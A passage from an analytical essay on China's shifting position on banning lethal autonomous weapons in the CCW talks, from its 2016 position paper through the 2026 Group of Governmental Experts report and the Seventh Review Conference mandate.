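The critics' main complaint predates the 2022 paper. In April 2018, Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, pointed out that a shutdown mechanism, or even limited human involvement, would take a weapon outside China's definition. She contrasted that definition with one in a 2011 dictionary of the Chinese armed forces, which described an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that distinguishes its targets is not indiscriminate, so the weapon the dictionary describes would escape the ban. On the day in 2018 that China announced its support for a ban, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

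Armies also seem to have little reason to want the weapon China described. A machine that attacks regardless of target may attack the side that launched it, and one that nobody can stop becomes a danger as soon as the plan changes. Kania thought China's military was especially unlikely to use such a weapon, because its command culture emphasizes central control and it hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom.

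Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found that China repeatedly supports a legal ban but promotes a definition of LAWS narrow enough to exclude the uses of AI it considers beneficial. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, says China kept this definition through the GGE's 2025 sessions. He adds that many weapons outside it could fail to distinguish civilians from combatants in cluttered surroundings.

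A narrow ban is defensible because, under the consensus rule, states can most easily agree on a prohibition that requires none of them to give up a weapon. It would establish that some machines are off limits before any army depends on them, and governments could widen it later. The July debate gave this argument some support, as Stop Killer Robots, which wanted far more than China did, listed the need for some prohibitions among the points many states already agreed on.

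But the same session showed the limits of that strategy. Russia rejected the need for any new rules, and Britain maintained that existing law was suitable. In its final report, the Group of Governmental Experts could only list the competing options, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, and recommend that the talks continue. A narrower ban does not win over a government that objects to any ban. It may also do some harm because, as Kania argued, it could implicitly legitimise the autonomous weapons it leaves out.

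### The French and German alternative

At the same session, France and Germany joined Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in supporting a simpler division, set out in Finland et al.'s *Working paper* (2022). They would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". They would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features, in effect the partially autonomous ones, by requiring human responsibility, "appropriate human control" and measures to reduce risk.

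The European ban applies whether or not a weapon learns or kills indiscriminately. It would therefore probably cover a machine with no operator and no off switch, which China's test misses. However, the word "completely" sets a high bar. A commander who orders the launch could argue that the weapon is still part of a responsible chain of command, even if nobody can influence it afterwards. The European ban covers more than China's, but it also allows a great deal of autonomy.

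On paper, China would ban fewer weapons than the Europeans but also approve fewer, because its terms for weapons that remain legal are stricter. China wants them "always under human control" and able to be "suspended at any time", while the European paper asks for "appropriate human control". Commenting on the European paper, Canada said that keeping control over a weapon's whole life does not necessarily mean controlling every system in real time. On that view, a missile that nobody can call back after launch may be lawful, but it is not acceptable under China's wording.

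### The dispute over "lethal"

The GGE had been arguing about the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapons systems" since before Li's time. In 2018 some delegations considered lethality essential because it was in the group's mandate, others wanted to examine the term further, and one suggestion was to leave the matter for later. In 2022 China argued that the CCW was not meant to prohibit all conventional weapons and that discussions straying from lethality would be contrary to the treaty's goal. But the blinding laser protocol that China cited as a model counts against this argument, because it bans a weapon that blinds people rather than killing them.

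Canada asked on 25 July whether the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China answered that it saw no problem, because the five features go together. This does not answer the objection, because a ban that covers only weapons with all five features would exempt a machine built to blind or injure, even if it had the other four.

Russia defended the word because it reflects the GGE's mandate, but that does not show that the mandate is wise. Venezuela replied that non-lethal weapons need regulation too, because nobody can eliminate the risk that someone will use them indiscriminately. Civil society groups had already argued that whether a weapon kills depends on how, where and when people use it. For example, a drone firing rubber bullets might only bruise someone, or it might kill them.

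The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, whether or not they are lethal. In *Autonomous weapons* (2022), a statement after the July session, it urged governments to take steps towards treaty negotiations. Its definition would include the drone with rubber bullets, but also air-defence systems that armies already use, so governments that adopted it would still have to decide which of those weapons to permit.

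## What kind of law China would accept

China had backed a treaty on autonomous weapons more than two years before Beijing announced Li's appointment. In December 2016, the *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. The delegation doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, thought they could not judge proportionality, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable. States are supposed to review whether their new weapons are lawful, but China argued that these reviews could not solve the problem because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding.

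By the end of Li's term, China had abandoned part of this reasoning. In 2022 it proposed that each government choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, which would vary between states just as the reviews do. In 2016 it had also dismissed "meaningful human control" as a vague concept that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. In 2021 it made human control its firmest demand but did not define the term.

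### The call for a ban in April 2018

In its next paper, filed in April 2018, China no longer supported a protocol, as Kania noticed. China asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and opposed any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

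Campaigners asked the delegation how far the ban would go. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the session, records that China supported a ban on use, but not on development or production. Human Rights Watch told delegates the same thing on the day of the announcement. The 2016 paper had also referred only to use, so the limit was less of a retreat than it looks. Li had no part in this as ambassador because his predecessor still held the post.

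The campaign added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then had 26 names. The campaign's own demand was much wider than China's, and Human Rights Watch urged governments that day to prevent development and production as well as use. Anyone who cites the list as evidence of China's position will therefore overstate what China supports.

Kania suspected that Beijing wanted to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces have to worry more about public opinion. According to Wareham, the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council (France, Russia, Britain and the United States) all rejected negotiations on new law at that session. China therefore risked little by making the call, since the consensus rule ensured that no protocol would follow. China may still have been sincere, and Kania also cites research by the political scientist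 Iain Johnston, who found that it has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrain it.

### What changed under Li

Li did not repeat the call in his speeches of September 2020 and October 2022. When he presented the position paper in December 2021, he said that rules were needed to stop AI becoming a tool for war or hegemony, according to the South China Morning Post. Such rules could be a treaty or a code of conduct. He may have said more in a GGE session whose record names only the country, so these speeches don't show whether he endorsed the use-only ban or dropped it.

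His delegation's papers are clearer. In 2021 China wanted a universal regime for military AI and did not mention a treaty. In July 2022 it returned to the model it had chosen in 2016, the blinding laser protocol. It suggested that governments "could consider following the example" of that protocol to prohibit weapons with all five of the characteristics China listed.

This time China wrote of prohibiting "such weapons systems", without mentioning use. Taken alone, those words could cover production too, but the choice of model suggests they do not. In the paper, China neither repeated nor withdrew the 2018 limit. On research and development, it asked countries only for more "self-restraint", and it did so in the passage on acceptable weapons.

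### What the blinding laser protocol forbids

CCW members adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in October 1995, before such lasers had become common in any army. Its first article bans states from using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, whether that is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The protocol does not ban developing, producing or stockpiling them, and it does not provide for inspections.

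The prohibition is deliberately narrow. It protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It does not apply if a laser lawfully used for another military purpose, such as disabling optical equipment, blinds a soldier as a side effect. States must still take feasible precautions against such accidents, including training. The protocol defines serious disability as visual acuity below 20/200 in both eyes.

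A protocol on the same pattern would go a little further than the ban China described in 2018, because it would also prohibit exports. That matters because China sells drones, and it did not say in 2022 whether it wanted to include an export ban.

The comparison with blinding lasers fails when someone has to decide whether a particular weapon is illegal. A doctor can examine a blinded soldier, and an engineer can work out what a laser's power and wavelength will do to an eye, but no similar test exists for autonomy. The words "specifically designed" would also be easy to exploit. A company could build a drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator, and say this was a fallback for jamming, not the purpose of the design.

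### The case for banning only use

China's papers contain much of the argument for banning use but not development, starting with the technology's civilian value. The software that lets a drone recognise a vehicle or fly in formation is much the same in farming, rescue work and war. A ban on development would have to identify forbidden research before anyone had built it into a weapon, whereas a ban on use applies only to what armies do in a conflict. China raised this worry about peaceful uses in 2022.

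That is a good reason to leave research alone, but a poor reason to allow the production of finished weapons. Many chemicals also have both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, to which China is a party, bans their development and production for hostile purposes but allows peaceful work.

A second argument against a production ban is that nobody could check it, so it might restrain only honest governments. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software, which a technician can change in minutes and few armies would show to a rival. A ban on use, however, would be no easier to check. After a strike, the wreckage of a drone that chose its own target looks the same as the wreckage of one that an officer directed, and the attacker holds the logs. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors,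 yet it bans development and production.

The best reason to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, and not their production, is self-defence. A government that gives up a weapon may one day face an enemy who kept it, and it will struggle to build countermeasures to something it has never studied. This is a serious objection to a production ban on autonomous weapons in general, but it has very little force against a ban limited to the weapons China proposed to prohibit. China defined these so narrowly that they would be useless in any lawful defence. A state would therefore lose almost nothing by not building them, and a treaty could still allow research into protection.

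### Why a use-only ban may fail in war

The case against banning only the use of these weapons is that, if production is legal, some governments will build them, train with them and include them in their war plans. A government that starts losing a war will then have the weapons at hand and a strong motive to use them. It will fear defeat more than a later legal penalty, so the ban will be weakest in the emergency it was written for. Its enemies can foresee this, so they will build their own stocks in advance.

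Much of the historical record supports this argument. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and germ weapons but not their manufacture, and several countries accumulated large stocks. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the protocol. However, the main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the law to restrain them, but the law may have helped. Governments later added the treaties of 1972 and 1993 because a ban on use had not been enough.

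A stockpile of autonomous weapons could be harder to see. An army could store ordinary remote-controlled drones, which no one proposes to ban, and load software that makes them autonomous when the enemy starts jamming its radio links. This makes a ban only on use fragile, but a ban on production would also have trouble with these drones because they would be legal until the update. Either kind of treaty would need rules on testing and software to cover them.

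China's 2016 paper contains a reason to ban development as well as use. It warned that the "development and use" of these weapons would lower the threshold and cost of war and make wars more frequent. If development contributes to that danger, a ban on use alone would leave part of it in place. Such a ban would still be better than nothing, because it would make an attack with the weapon plainly illegal and, if it followed the protocol on blinding lasers, would also stop sales. But the arguments for keeping production legal are weak for a weapon as extreme as the one China described.

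### A treaty "when conditions are ripe"

After Li left Geneva, China continued to support a binding treaty, but only once conditions were right. In October 2024, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) called it necessary to negotiate a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and expressed hope that states would soon agree on definition, characterisation and scope. A year later, the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) said that states should first seek consensus on working characterisations and on what the rules would cover, then negotiate a treaty once conditions were "mature".

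China had already taken this approach in 2016, when it called definition and scope the precondition for discussing anything else. Starting there is sensible because negotiators need to know what they are regulating, but it also makes a law easy to postpone, since any government can keep disputing the definition. China did not explain who would decide that conditions were ripe, and in a body that works by consensus, one unconvinced government can block that decision. It also did not say in either speech whether the treaty would cover production.

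China's working paper for the November 2025 meeting of CCW members did not mention a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In it, China supported further GGE discussions under the existing mandate and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible". It cited the 2021 position paper and the ethics paper as past contributions, but not the 2022 paper that had proposed a prohibition. This is weak evidence of a retreat, because China had endorsed a treaty in New York only weeks earlier and offered the two papers as examples, not a full list. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, so other delegations had no chance to ask about the omission there.

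### How China voted in New York

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Votes in favour in the full Assembly rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, an online post, but these totals do not show how China voted. The 2024 resolution set up two days of consultations in New York, open to every UN member, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

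China abstained in the full General Assembly in December 2025, as it had in the First Committee the month before. The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against, while Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Poland, Argentina and Nicaragua abstained with China.

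The resolution called for the GGE's elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiations", and otherwise only encouraged states to hold further exchanges. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "a modest approach" and criticised it for not launching negotiations. China's abstention is consistent with its view that the time for a treaty had not come, and also with a wish to keep the subject in the CCW. China did not join the United States and Russia in opposing the resolution, but it still withheld support from a text that asked for less than the treaty it says it wants.

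### The GGE's report of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the GGE adopted by consensus a set of elements for an instrument. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented them the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, records the session. The elements include a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The group left open whether the instrument would be binding.

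China welcomed the report. By not blocking it, China had also accepted a common characterisation, which it had said must come before a treaty. The Chinese delegate supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and hoped the conference would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus-based negotiations. Those negotiations are about the mandate for the next round of work, so the statement does not show support for treaty talks. The delegate did not say that conditions for a treaty were now riper.

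Austria and Russia took more definite positions than China. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, and thought states should decide for themselves how to keep weapons under human control. China's statement was compatible with either negotiating a protocol or continuing discussions. It was more favourable to new rules than Russia's, but it did not ask for a treaty.

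Austria also complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced late changes to the report and had important paragraphs deleted. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blamed those two countries for weakening the text.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations.

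Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and followed the wording of the mandate as delegates rewrote it in private.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate, finishing by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
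| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates said its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The final decision gives states until 2028 and does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).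 Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States.

Neither Løvold nor the ABC News report mentions China. China did not block the final text, which any objection would have stopped, but neither did Austria or Russia. China could have disliked the word "negotiate" and let Russia object, or it could have argued for a protocol and then accepted what was left. Without a Chinese statement or a record of the closed meetings, there is no sound way to tell which.

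The mandate suits nearly every position China has taken since 2016, because states could use it to write a ban like the one on blinding laser weapons, a set of ethical norms, or a mix of both. Løvold objects that the mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. China has the same veto, and by 2028 it will have to show whether it thinks conditions are ripe.
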